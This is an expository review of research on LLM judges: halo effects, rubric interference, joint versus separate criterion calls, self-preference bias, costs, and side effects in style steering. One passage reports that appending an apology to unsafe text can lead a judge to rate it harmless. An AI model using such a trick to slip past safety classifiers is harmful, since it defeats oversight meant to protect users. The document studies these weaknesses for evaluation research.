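- Trade-off sensitivity is the share of conflicting prompts on which the judge gives different answers for at least one pair of criteria that really do conflict.
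- The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge gets both answers right.

OpenAI's o4-mini had the best pluralistic accuracy, which requires a correct verdict on every criterion for a prompt. It scored 32.8% on open-ended answers and 53.2% on reasoning. It was right on 69.7% of individual open-ended verdicts, and each prompt has 3.3 criteria on average. If its mistakes were unrelated to one another, it would get every criterion right on about 30% of prompts, so the low open-ended score mostly reflects the need to get several verdicts right at once.

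The conflict matching rate is more revealing because a judge that always picks its overall favorite gives the same answer for both criteria and so scores zero. If a judge has accuracy p on each criterion and its mistakes on the two are unrelated, it should score about p².

| Judge | Open-ended: accuracy / both right / p² | Reasoning: accuracy / both right / p² |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% / 43.1% / 48.5% | 80.9% / 65.8% / 65.4% |
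| GPT-5 | 68.5% / 38.5% / 46.9% | 77.4% / 56.6% / 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% / 44.9% / 48.4% | 69.8% / 55.2% / 48.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1% / 33.7% / 42.4% | 69.8% / 47.7% / 48.7% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2% / 8.4% / 30.4% | 59.5% / 13.2% / 35.4% |

The p² values are rough, since accuracy varies by criterion and the averages include prompts without a conflict. Still, on open-ended answers, all five judges resolved fewer conflicts than expected if their mistakes were unrelated, which suggests that something pulled their verdicts towards the same response. On reasoning, the first four judges show little of this shortfall.

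Trade-off sensitivity provides further evidence of this. On a conflicting prompt with three criteria, a judge that flipped a coin for each criterion would give different answers for a conflicting pair 75% of the time. The highest score on open-ended answers was 66.5%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models' verdicts on different criteria were evidently not independent. A halo effect would explain this, and so would position bias, because a judge that tends to favor the first response does so on every criterion.

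Length may partly explain the better results on reasoning. Efficiency often conflicts with exploration, and the longer response usually explores more while the shorter one is more efficient. Xiong and colleagues left efficiency out of one analysis because response length largely determines it. As with the pancake answers, a judge could get both criteria right by counting words.

UnifiedReward-7B comes closest to a judge that ignores the criterion. It is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to judge, and most such training uses overall preferences. The training slightly raised accuracy on open-ended answers, from 54.4% to 55.2%, but halved the conflict matching rate, from 17.3% to 8.4%. R1-Reward, another judge built on the same model, improved from 17.3% to 20.4% on the same measure and declined slightly on reasoning. Judge training therefore does not always make this problem worse, but when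 it does, a gain in accuracy can hide it.

Xiong and colleagues made the benchmark deliberately hard by excluding most pairs with very different lengths and every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all chose the same overall winner. Judges would probably do better on ordinary pairs, where the differences are larger and the criteria conflict less often. But the conflicting pairs matter most for training, because a reward model can learn to separate one criterion from another only from them.

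### Good essays are good in several ways

Suppose a judge's scores for organization and grammar correlate at 0.6. This could be a halo effect, or people who organize their essays well may also tend to write correct sentences. The overlap that Wojtowicz and colleagues found between their dimensions has the same ambiguity.

The raw correlation between scores on two criteria is a poor measure of halo, as an invented example shows. Each score is the sum of the essay's overall quality, with a variance of 1, and a part specific to the criterion, with a variance of 0.6. Without any halo, scores on two criteria have a correlation of 1 / 1.6 = 0.63. Adding a mistaken general impression, with a variance of 0.2, to all of the judge's scores for an essay raises the correlation only to 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67. If one could first subtract the essay's overall quality from each score, the same impression would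 raise the correlation from 0 to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, estimated this second figure, the residual halo, for 12 language models that graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. The models scored each essay on five official competencies. A statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Sunkavalli standardized the residuals, calculated their correlation for each pair of competencies, and averaged the correlations for each judge.

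The mean across the judges was 0.264, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. The raw correlations were higher, between 0.48 and 0.79. The raw correlation among the human scores was 0.64.

Sunkavalli preregistered a comparison with trained human raters. No trained raters were available for the Portuguese essays, so the human figures came from two sets of English essays. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled value of 0.148. The judges had to score more than 0.10 above the pooled value to count as having more halo than people, and they exceeded that margin by 0.016.

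That result did not survive a fairer test. Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges grade the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and then fitted one statistical model to all the scores:

| English essays | Judges: range (median) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The direction reversed, and on both sets no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human. Sunkavalli treats this check as replacing the registered comparison but considers the question unresolved, partly because the check was added after the first result was known. The 0.264 figure is therefore not evidence that judges have more halo than people.

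The human raters' scores were the same in both analyses, yet their residual halo rose from at most 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose two raters each add their general impression of an essay, h₁ and h₂, to every score they give it. If the statistical model estimates quality from these two raters alone, its estimate includes the average of their impressions. The first rater's residuals then contain (h₁ − h₂) / 2, which has half the variance of h₁ if the impressions are unrelated. With 11 judges in the same analysis, the estimate depends mostly on the judges' scores, so almost all of h₁ stays in the residuals.

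The joint analysis is also biased. If a human rater thinks better of an essay than the models do, they will score it higher on every trait, and the calculation will count this as halo. Residual halo measures a shared deviation from an estimate of quality, and the estimate may be wrong. It can also include real overlap between traits, since two competencies that both depend on good argument will correlate even among equally good essays.

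Comparisons between judges in the same analysis are more reliable. On the Portuguese essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a residual halo of 0.15 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had 0.49, although their total scores agreed with the human totals almost equally well (correlations of 0.51 and 0.50). A developer who compared only their agreement with human totals would miss this difference in halo. Newer versions did not consistently have less residual halo. It fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, but rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. All these judges scored the five competencies in a single call, which may encourage a halo.

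### What agreement with people leaves out

These tests examine discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure of one quality should not also pick up others. The term comes from measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with how to measure abstract qualities. The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that early research on judges relied instead on convergent validity, the requirement that a judge's scores correlate with an accepted measure, usually human ratings. A fluency judge can meet that requirement without measuring fluency. If fluent summaries also tend to be relevant, a judge that scores only relevance will still agree with people's fluency scores to some extent.

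Chehbouni and colleagues also question the human ratings. SummEval's original instructions define fluency by how well written and grammatical the individual sentences are. Of three later papers that used SummEval to test judges, one gave the judge no definition of fluency and one wrote its own. The third used the original definition but added the term "disfluency", which refers to a disorder of speech. The scales also differed, and some judges rated each summary alone, while the human raters had compared five at a time. Under these conditions, a correlation with human scores does not show that the judge and the human raters were measuring the same thing.

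Judges can also be misled about safety, which seems a much clearer criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues describe research in which adding an apology to an unsafe text could lead a judge to classify it as harmless. Apologies often accompany refusals, so they are a good clue to harmlessness in ordinary data, but an apology does not make dangerous instructions safer. A judge that used this clue would score better on ordinary test sets.

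Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the winners in public sets of response pairs from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and short sequences of characters. The best classifier matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench and 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench, where guessing would match 50%. On RM-Bench, whose designers deliberately varied the style of both responses, the figure was only 54.7%. These labels record overall preference or correctness, so the results don't measure confusion between criteria, but they show that a judge can agree with labels well above chance while using very little of what the labels are meant to assess.

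According to Chehbouni and colleagues, Feuer and colleagues found that judges give different criteria different weights without being told to, and score the criteria inconsistently as a result. A judge has to weigh criteria somehow when a prompt asks for an overall winner. The models in *JudgeProfile* agreed on which pancake answer was deeper but not on which was better, so they must have valued depth differently or given weight to other things. The weighting becomes a problem when the prompt states the weights and the judge uses others, or when the prompt names only one criterion and the judge still counts the rest.

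Unequal weights in an overall verdict therefore don't prove that other qualities affect single-criterion verdicts. Showing that would require asking a judge about a single criterion and finding that the qualities with a large weight in its overall verdict also change its answer. Hu and colleagues' test without a criterion comes close, because the contradictions and grammatical errors that lowered the score in that test were the same ones that affected scores on unrelated criteria.

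Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, has replied to another part of Feuer and colleagues' work. They had compared four judges using Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items ranks whatever is being tested. They calculated it separately for each criterion in the rubric, with the benchmark's questions as the items. For K items with an average correlation of r, its standardized form is

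K · r / (1 + (K − 1) · r)

Zhu objects that this number depends on the responses as well as the judge. To show this, Zhu built 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims that it either did or did not contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the lists, producing 180 usable outputs, and was wrong on 4.72% of the individual claims. The version of alpha for yes-or-no items was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the responses differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

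Zhu accepts that Feuer and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all four judges the same benchmark. But a higher alpha still need not mean a more accurate judge, because repeated mistakes can raise it. In Zhu's data, randomly scattered mistakes would have produced an alpha of about 0.47. The actual mistakes clustered within questions and responses, which raised it to 0.52.

The same thing can happen with a halo effect. If a judge rates a response on ten criteria and lets one general impression influence all ten, the ratings correlate more strongly and alpha goes up. A team that chose its judge by alpha across criteria could end up with the judge that separates the criteria least. Zhu's objection applies only to the statistic, so Feuer and colleagues may still be right about the weights.

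## Asking about one criterion at a time or several together

A separate call asks the judge about one criterion, while a joint call asks for a verdict on each of several. In a joint call, the judge writes its verdicts one after another, so when it judges tone, for example, it may already have its own remarks about accuracy in context. The residual halo that Sunkavalli measured came from joint calls. Separate calls remove the influence of earlier verdicts, but judges can still confuse criteria, as they did in *Multi-Crit* even though each request named only one.

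Joint calls use fewer tokens, because the judge reads the request and both responses once instead of once per criterion. They may also help the judge tell the criteria apart. A judge asked only which pancake answer is more relevant may count a factual error against relevance because it has nowhere else to record it. If truthfulness is also on the list, the judge can record the error there and call relevance a tie. Studies from 2026 have tested both formats, and their results seem at first to conflict.

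### Verdicts that change with the list

A judge free of this kind of confusion would give the same verdict on a criterion whatever other criteria came with it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) writes this requirement as

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

where M(c, R)[r] is the judge's verdict on criterion r for conversation c, and R and R′ are any two lists that include r. The study calls a violation rubric interference and looks for it with four tests, all on single responses, not pairs:

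- Expansion compares the verdict from a separate call with the verdict from a joint call on the full list.
- Subsetting compares a short list with a longer one that contains it.
- Reordering shuffles the list without changing its content.
- Noise adds criteria written for unrelated conversations.

In the expansion test, the researchers used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with a checklist for each. Qwen3-32B gave a fully matching set of verdicts on only 36% of the samples. A single changed verdict keeps a set from fully matching, so this figure is much lower than the 88.7% of individual verdicts that matched. If the mismatches were random, a checklist of eight or nine items would fully match about 36% of the time. The estimate is also imprecise because the researchers kept only a tenth of their 500 conversations for testing. The 36% represents 18 conversations out of 50,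 with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 50%.

Smaller models changed more verdicts: 81.9% matched for Qwen3-8B and 73.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Verdicts also matched less often on graded scales. On ResearchQA, where judges grade answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, 72.0% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched exactly.

As the list of criteria grew from two to eight, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint grades on ResearchQA widened from 0.20 to 0.36 levels. On HealthBench, the share of matching verdicts fell only slightly, from 89.5% to 88.4%, and most of the disagreement was already present with two criteria.

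Reordering a HealthBench checklist left 90.0% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts the same, and adding unrelated criteria left 89.2% the same. Both figures are close to the 88.7% from expansion, so almost any change to a long prompt may alter some verdicts, regardless of what the other criteria are. Ordinary randomness doesn't explain the changes, since repeated runs with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time. But none of the four tests measures how often a verdict on a criterion judged alone would change after a trivial edit to its own prompt.

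One example suggests that criteria affect each other. Qwen3-14B graded a short answer about business ethics on comprehension, factuality and readability, each from 1 to 5. It gave 3, 3 and 4 when it graded each criterion in a separate call, and 4, 2 and 4 when it graded all three in one call. On factuality, its separate analysis said that the concept was accurate but a citation was missing, while its joint analysis said that there was no factual evidence at all. The total was 10 both times, so a developer comparing only totals would have missed the change.

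### Training a judge to ignore the rest of the list

The same study offers a remedy called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA). It trains a judge to reason in a joint call as it would in separate calls, using no outside labels:

1. The judge writes a joint evaluation, with an analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
2. A program splits the text into those parts.
3. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, reads each analysis with only that one criterion in its prompt and computes the probability of every possible next token.
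4. Training moves the judge's own probabilities, computed with the full list in view, towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's parameters then follow the judge's, but very slowly, which keeps the target stable.

The quantity to minimize is

average of D(p, q) over the analysis tokens + 0.4 · average of D′(p, q′) over the remaining tokens

where p is the judge's distribution over next tokens, q is the teacher's with one criterion in view, q′ is the teacher's with the full list, and D and D′ measure how far apart two distributions are. The remaining tokens include the verdicts, so training never pushes a verdict directly towards its separate-call version. The verdict can change only through the analysis that leads up to it. The researchers also shuffle the list at each step and sometimes add unrelated criteria.

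The table shows how often separate and joint calls gave all the same verdicts on a sample, before and after training. FLASK, the source of the business ethics example, has three criteria per response.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
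| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

The gains on graded scales are large, but Qwen3-32B gained nothing on HealthBench. Some of the skill carried over to new material, since Qwen3-14B trained on ResearchQA also became more consistent on FLASK. Attention patterns in ten samples fit the intended explanation. When Qwen3-14B analyzed the second criterion, 16.8% of its attention went to its analysis of the first before training, and 4.8% afterwards.

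SARA also has practical limits. When Qwen3-14B reasoned in a free-form hidden block before answering, as many current models do, full matches on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%, partly because the program could not cleanly split that text by criterion. Trained judges also write more. Qwen3-32B's joint reports on HealthBench grew from an average of 466 tokens to 762, which offsets some of the saving from joint calls.

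A more basic problem is that SARA treats the separate verdicts as correct. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can supply useful context and that their method cannot tell helpful context from harmful interference. Their only outside check on HealthBench is agreement with GPT-4.1, itself a language model:

| Judge | Separate calls | Joint calls | Joint calls after SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
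| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

For the two smallest judges, joint calls agreed with GPT-4.1 more often than separate calls. Training made Qwen3-8B more consistent, but it agreed with GPT-4.1 less often, as one would expect if it was copying its own weaker verdicts. Llama changed in the opposite direction. With 50 conversations, differences of a point or two mean little.

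### Agreement with people

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared the formats against human labels. They collected 2,205 response pairs in seven languages, and for each pair an annotator chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges then labeled the pairs, both with one call for all the criteria and with a separate call for each. They used each format with and without writing a short rationale before the verdict.

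The measure is macro-F1. For each label (A, B or tie), F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts with that label that are right and the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the three scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. With joint calls and no rationales, the twelve judges averaged about 38 out of 100. The table shows how many points each change of format added or removed. The last column includes only the seven judges that gave a usable verdict at least 90% of the time in every format.

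| Change | All 12 judges | 7 reliable judges |
|---|---|---|
| Joint to separate, no rationales | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Joint to separate, with rationales | −3.0 | −2.3 |
| Adding rationales to joint calls | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Adding rationales to separate calls | −1.5 | −2.0 |

Without rationales, separating the criteria made almost no difference on average. With rationales, it lowered every judge's score. About half of the 3.0-point drop comes from joint calls scoring higher with rationales. That improvement comes mostly from formatting, because the three weakest judges gained 7.0 points on average while producing far more answers that the program could read. The other half is harder to attribute to formatting, because the reliable judges lost 2.0 points when they had to give reasons in separate calls.

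Ties may explain part of that loss. The annotators called 94.6% of pairs tied on safety and 72.4% tied on truthfulness, but only 13.8% tied on overall quality, and judges named a winner far more often than people did. A judge asked to write only about truthfulness may keep looking until it finds a difference, which in a joint call it could mention under another criterion. The separate rationales were about twice as long, at 65 words against 33. Asking for them lost 4.6 points on truthfulness, 1.7 on safety and 1.3 on relevance, and made almost no difference on naturalness and overall quality. Ties can't explain all of the loss, because safety had more ties than truthfulness but lost less.

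Safety scores also depend on very few cases. The annotators picked a winner on safety in only one French comparison and one Spanish comparison, yet the labels A and B, which mark a winner, make up two thirds of macro-F1. Accuracy is less sensitive to this, and it fell too, by 4.9 points across the twelve judges when they gave rationales in separate calls instead of joint ones.

The design favors joint calls in two ways. First, Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompt wordings in joint calls only, then used the best one for each language in the other formats. Second, the human labels were collected much like joint calls, with one annotator judging all five criteria on one screen. The guidelines told annotators to treat each criterion independently, but if their overall impression of a response influenced their answers anyway, a judge with a similar bias would match them better. The two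 responses each win on at least one specific criterion in only 10.2% of comparisons, so this bias would do little to lower a judge's score on the benchmark. Because each pair had only one annotator, agreement between annotators can't be measured.

### How both results can be true

The interference study counts verdicts that change between formats, while *PRIMEAPE* counts verdicts that match a person's. A yes-or-no verdict that changes must be right in one format and wrong in the other. If as many verdicts change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same no matter how many change.

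The GPT-4.1 figures allow a rough version of this count. Qwen3-32B changed 11.3% of its HealthBench verdicts between formats, and its agreement with GPT-4.1 was 1.5 points higher with separate calls. So only the separate verdict matched GPT-4.1 in about 6.4% of all cases, and only the joint verdict in about 4.9%. For Qwen3-8B, only the joint verdict matched in about 11.3% of all cases, and only the separate one in about 6.9%. Many of the changes that look like interference may therefore be corrections, at least for the smaller judge.

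Whether judges write rationales doesn't explain the conflict by itself. The judges in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* wrote an analysis for each criterion in both formats, which corresponds to the version of *PRIMEAPE* where separate calls did worst. Both studies used Qwen3-32B as a judge. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* treated its separate verdicts as the standard, but in *PRIMEAPE* its separate verdicts matched people less well than its joint verdicts did.

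The tasks differ in ways that could matter, however. In HealthBench, a judge decides whether one response meets each of up to 32 specific requirements, of which the study used at most ten per sample. The judge can check a requirement such as naming a particular warning sign without seeing the others. The judge in *PRIMEAPE* decides which of two responses is better on five broad qualities. Because these qualities overlap, the judge has more to gain from seeing where one ends and another begins, and there are also more ways to call a tie. No study has varied the type of criterion while keeping the judges and the source of the labels the same, so the effect of these differences remains a guess.

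### The same judges in both formats

Rao and Callison-Burch come closer to a fair comparison. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each give and explain the 5,003 verdicts in both formats, then compared these verdicts with human labels on nine sets of material.

Only four of the 27 comparisons, each of one judge on one set, showed a statistically significant difference before correction for the number of tests. Asking about several criteria together raised accuracy by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. It lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Luna on answers to questions from Reddit, and by 4.5 for Gemini on a set of assistant replies. Over all nine sets, asking about criteria together was more accurate by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Without ELLIPSE, the differences were −0.5, −0.7 and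 +1.2, none clearly different from zero.

The ELLIPSE gain seems to come more from less severe grading than from better separation of the criteria. All three judges graded these essays much lower than the human raters did. Luna's grades averaged 1.28 levels below the raters' when it judged one criterion at a time and 1.05 levels below when it judged several together. In the joint calls, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

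Rao and Callison-Burch also ran a control that the interference study lacks. They sent about a tenth of the joint requests a second time, unchanged:

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between formats | Verdicts that differ when the joint call is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek | 22.6% | 12.1% |

More than half of the format's apparent effect is thus roughly what a plain rerun would produce. Comparing the formats on the repeated sample alone, Rao and Callison-Burch put the excess over a rerun at 9.5 points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. Some interference remains, but the two formats ran eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could have added to it.

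### Splitting one grade into parts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, tests whether a judge grades a response better as a whole or in pieces. The tests used student essays, harmful requests and two sets of biology tasks, all with expert grades. In the "single rubric" method, the judge gets the complete grading instructions and gives one score. In "criteria decomposition", a model first breaks the instructions into a tree of smaller criteria, and an optimizer sets the weight of each by minimizing the error on 85 artificial examples. In the "list-of-items" method, the judge answers yes or no to one item per call, and a program adds up the points.

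The single rubric did best overall, and decomposition consistently did worse. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, with item-by-item calls as an option for small models or long checklists. Their headline result, an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower, comes from comparing the single rubric with baseline judges such as Prometheus and GPT-4.1 nano. Those baselines also used single-rubric prompts, so the gain reflects the stronger models, not the benefit of keeping criteria together.

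The study is also only indirect evidence about labels for one criterion. Experts gave each essay a single holistic grade, so a weighted sum of separate scores has to reproduce how they combined the essay's qualities. A judge could score every part correctly and still get the total wrong because the weights are wrong. The biology questions with up to 22 listed items test separate calls more directly, but there are only 48 such questions. All five judges were models from 2024 and 2025 without extended reasoning.

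### Self-preference and voting across criteria

Judges tend to favor responses from their own model family, and joint calls could strengthen this bias through the shared stylistic cues that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* describes. In *PRIMEAPE*, nine of twelve pairs of a judge and a related writer showed a self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. Self-preference averaged 5.7 points on overall quality and 5.3 on naturalness, but only 1.7 on safety. Mikhailov and colleagues cite Pombal and colleagues (2026), who similarly found more self-preference on subjective criteria such as tone than on verifiable ones such as following instructions. *PRIMEAPE* measured the bias only in joint calls, though, so it can't show whether separate calls reduce it.

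One possible remedy is to replace the question "Which is better overall?" with five narrower ones and let the majority decide. Whether that helps depends on how the bias is spread. Suppose a judge compares its own response with an equally good one and picks its own 60% of the time when asked about overall quality. The vote would then come out as follows, if the five verdicts are independent unless stated otherwise:

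| Lean towards its own response on the five criteria | How often it wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 60% on two, 50% on three | 57.5% |
| 60% on all five, and the verdicts always agree | 60% |
| 60% on all five | 68.3% |

Voting reduces scattered errors but strengthens a bias that all the criteria share. In the last row, the judge is more biased than it was with one overall question. If the other response is clearly better and the judge wrongly picks its own response on only 30% of single criteria, the same vote cuts the error to 16%. Voting is therefore most useful when the criteria are mostly verifiable or the responses differ a lot. Several narrow wins can also outvote a serious failure, as in the *Personalized Soups* evaluation.

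### Calls and costs for 10,000 pairs

For 10,000 response pairs and five criteria, the number of calls is the number of pairs, times the number of orders in which the judge sees the two responses, times the number of calls per order:

| Format | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate calls | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| One joint call on five criteria | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Joint calls that put each criterion first once | 50,000 | 100,000 |
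| Overall preference only | 10,000 | 20,000 |

A majority vote requires no calls beyond those for the separate or joint verdicts it counts. The third row shows how many calls are needed to balance the order of both the criteria and the responses. With five rotations of the list, asking about the criteria together uses as many calls as asking about them separately.

The bill grows much more slowly than the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch's separate format needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek. A judge writes out its reasoning for each criterion in either format, and that text is the expensive part. Some providers also charge less for instructions that repeat at the start of every request. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch paid per verdict, the 100,000 verdicts from both orders would cost:

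| Judge | Separate calls | Joint calls |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | $37 | $20 |
| DeepSeek | $84 | $68 |
| Gemini | $412 | $230 |

These estimates are low because their judges read one response at a time, and a pair has more text. The extra text would add more to the separate column, where the judge reads it five times. With joint calls, a developer can shuffle the criteria for every pair at no extra cost. This keeps a criterion from always following the same one, although its place in the list still affects each verdict.

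## Whether steering by one criterion changes other qualities

In *Personalized Soups*, putting criteria in the prompt made responses less helpful overall, but an overall score can't show which qualities got worse. Identifying them requires measuring several qualities separately, before and after steering. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) did this by having models rewrite existing texts, so every quality had a known starting value.

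### From a text to a point

Chang and colleagues measured four qualities with formulas:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59, which approximates a US school grade.
- Formality rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Vocabulary diversity is the average number of words a text runs before it becomes too repetitive.
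- Length is based on the word count.

A formula has no halo effect, so bad results can't come from a judge confusing one quality with another. But a formula is cruder than a reader. When Llama 3.1 8B compared the original texts with their rewrites, it agreed with the formulas about the direction of change 84% of the time for length, 73% for difficulty and formality, and 67% for diversity.

The researchers rescaled each quality to run from 0 to 1 over the middle 95% of 8,303 texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels. For reading difficulty, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9. Each text is then a point with four coordinates, one for each quality. A request is a target point that differs from the text's point only in the qualities the user wants to change.

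Write z₀ for the original text, z* for the target and ẑ for the rewrite. The steering error is the distance by which the rewrite misses the target:

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

This error has two parts. Let d be the distance from z₀ to z*, a the distance the rewrite moved in the requested direction, and b its distance from the straight line through z₀ and z*. Then

miscalibration = |d − a| / d

orthogonality = b / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

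Miscalibration is the part of the requested change that the model missed or overshot. Orthogonality measures how much the text changed in qualities other than the requested one, relative to its total change. Despite the name, a high value is bad. A value of 0 means that no other qualities changed, and 1 means that all the change was in other qualities.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.8 and a formality of 0.6, and the user wants it easier to read but equally formal. The target is (0.4, 0.6), which lowers the reading level from about grade 11 to grade 7. The table shows three possible rewrites.

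| Rewrite | Point | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, but less formal | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Hardly changed | (0.77, 0.58) | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Exact copy | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the first row, the text moved 0.3 in the requested direction and 0.2 perpendicular to it, so its orthogonality is 0.2 / √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.55. The second rewrite lost only a tenth as much formality but has the same orthogonality, because the measure depends on the direction of the movement, not its size. For an exact copy the formula gives 0/0, which the study evidently counts as 0, so a model can get a perfect score by returning the text unchanged.

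### How far the rewrites missed

The main test used 64 texts, with 32 requests for each. Each request asked for changes of 0.1 to 0.7 in three of the four qualities, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. Chang and colleagues grouped the changes into the same sizes before scoring them, so that models weren't penalized for the vagueness of these words. The default prompt also told the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward.

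The tested models came from the GPT, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, all from 2025 or earlier. Picking random levels for each quality would give a median steering error of 0.770, compared with 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. But orthogonality hardly improved, and the best median was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B.

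Because each request named three qualities, that figure combines side effects on unrequested qualities with uneven changes in the requested ones. If a user asks for 0.5 more length and 0.5 more formality and the model delivers only the length, orthogonality is 0.71, even though no unrequested quality has changed. The figure therefore does not mean that 72% of the change was in qualities the user hadn't mentioned.

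Looking only at reading difficulty and formality gives clearer evidence. When a request mentioned difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites tended to become more formal as they became harder to read. Its median steering error was 0.404 for requests to change both qualities in the same direction and 0.535 for requests to change them in opposite directions. The largest model from each of the other three families also did worse on requests for opposite changes.

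### How much the remedies helped

The choice of prompt mostly affected how much Llama 3.1 8B changed the text. Suggesting specific edits and removing the instruction to change nothing else reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high with every prompt.

Best-of-N sampling generates N rewrites and keeps the one closest to the target. With four attempts, the 8B model's median steering error fell to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's error with one attempt. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely on its first attempt. Each further doubling of N reduced the error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a score for every quality that should stay the same, which is easy to compute for length but hard for tone.

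Chang and colleagues then trained the 8B model by reinforcement learning, with steering error as the penalty. Each request named only one of two qualities, difficulty or formality. In this setup, orthogonality measures only side effects. The table gives averages for 1,024 requests on new texts.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
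| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on steering error made the model much better at making the requested change but did not reduce orthogonality, which measures unrequested change. The untrained model averaged 0.147 and the trained model 0.160, but the untrained model copied the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, while the trained model never did. If those copies were scored as 0, the untrained model averaged about 0.17 on the other texts, slightly worse than the trained model. Training on orthogonality alone nearly eliminated unrequested change but made the model worse at carrying out the request.

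When requests named both qualities, average orthogonality (lower is better) rose after training from 0.216 to 0.322 for changes in the same direction and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 for changes in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues present the smaller gap between the two as evidence of more independent control, but the gap shrank mainly because the same-direction score got worse. Less copying may explain part of that increase.

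### Three causes of side effects

Some qualities overlap by definition. For example, shorter sentences always lower the Flesch-Kincaid grade if the words stay the same length. Formulas can also show side effects that readers might not notice. The trained model made a news story "much more informal" by adding words such as "like" and "totally", which lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words. The story's Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, though many people would probably not find the chatty version harder to read.

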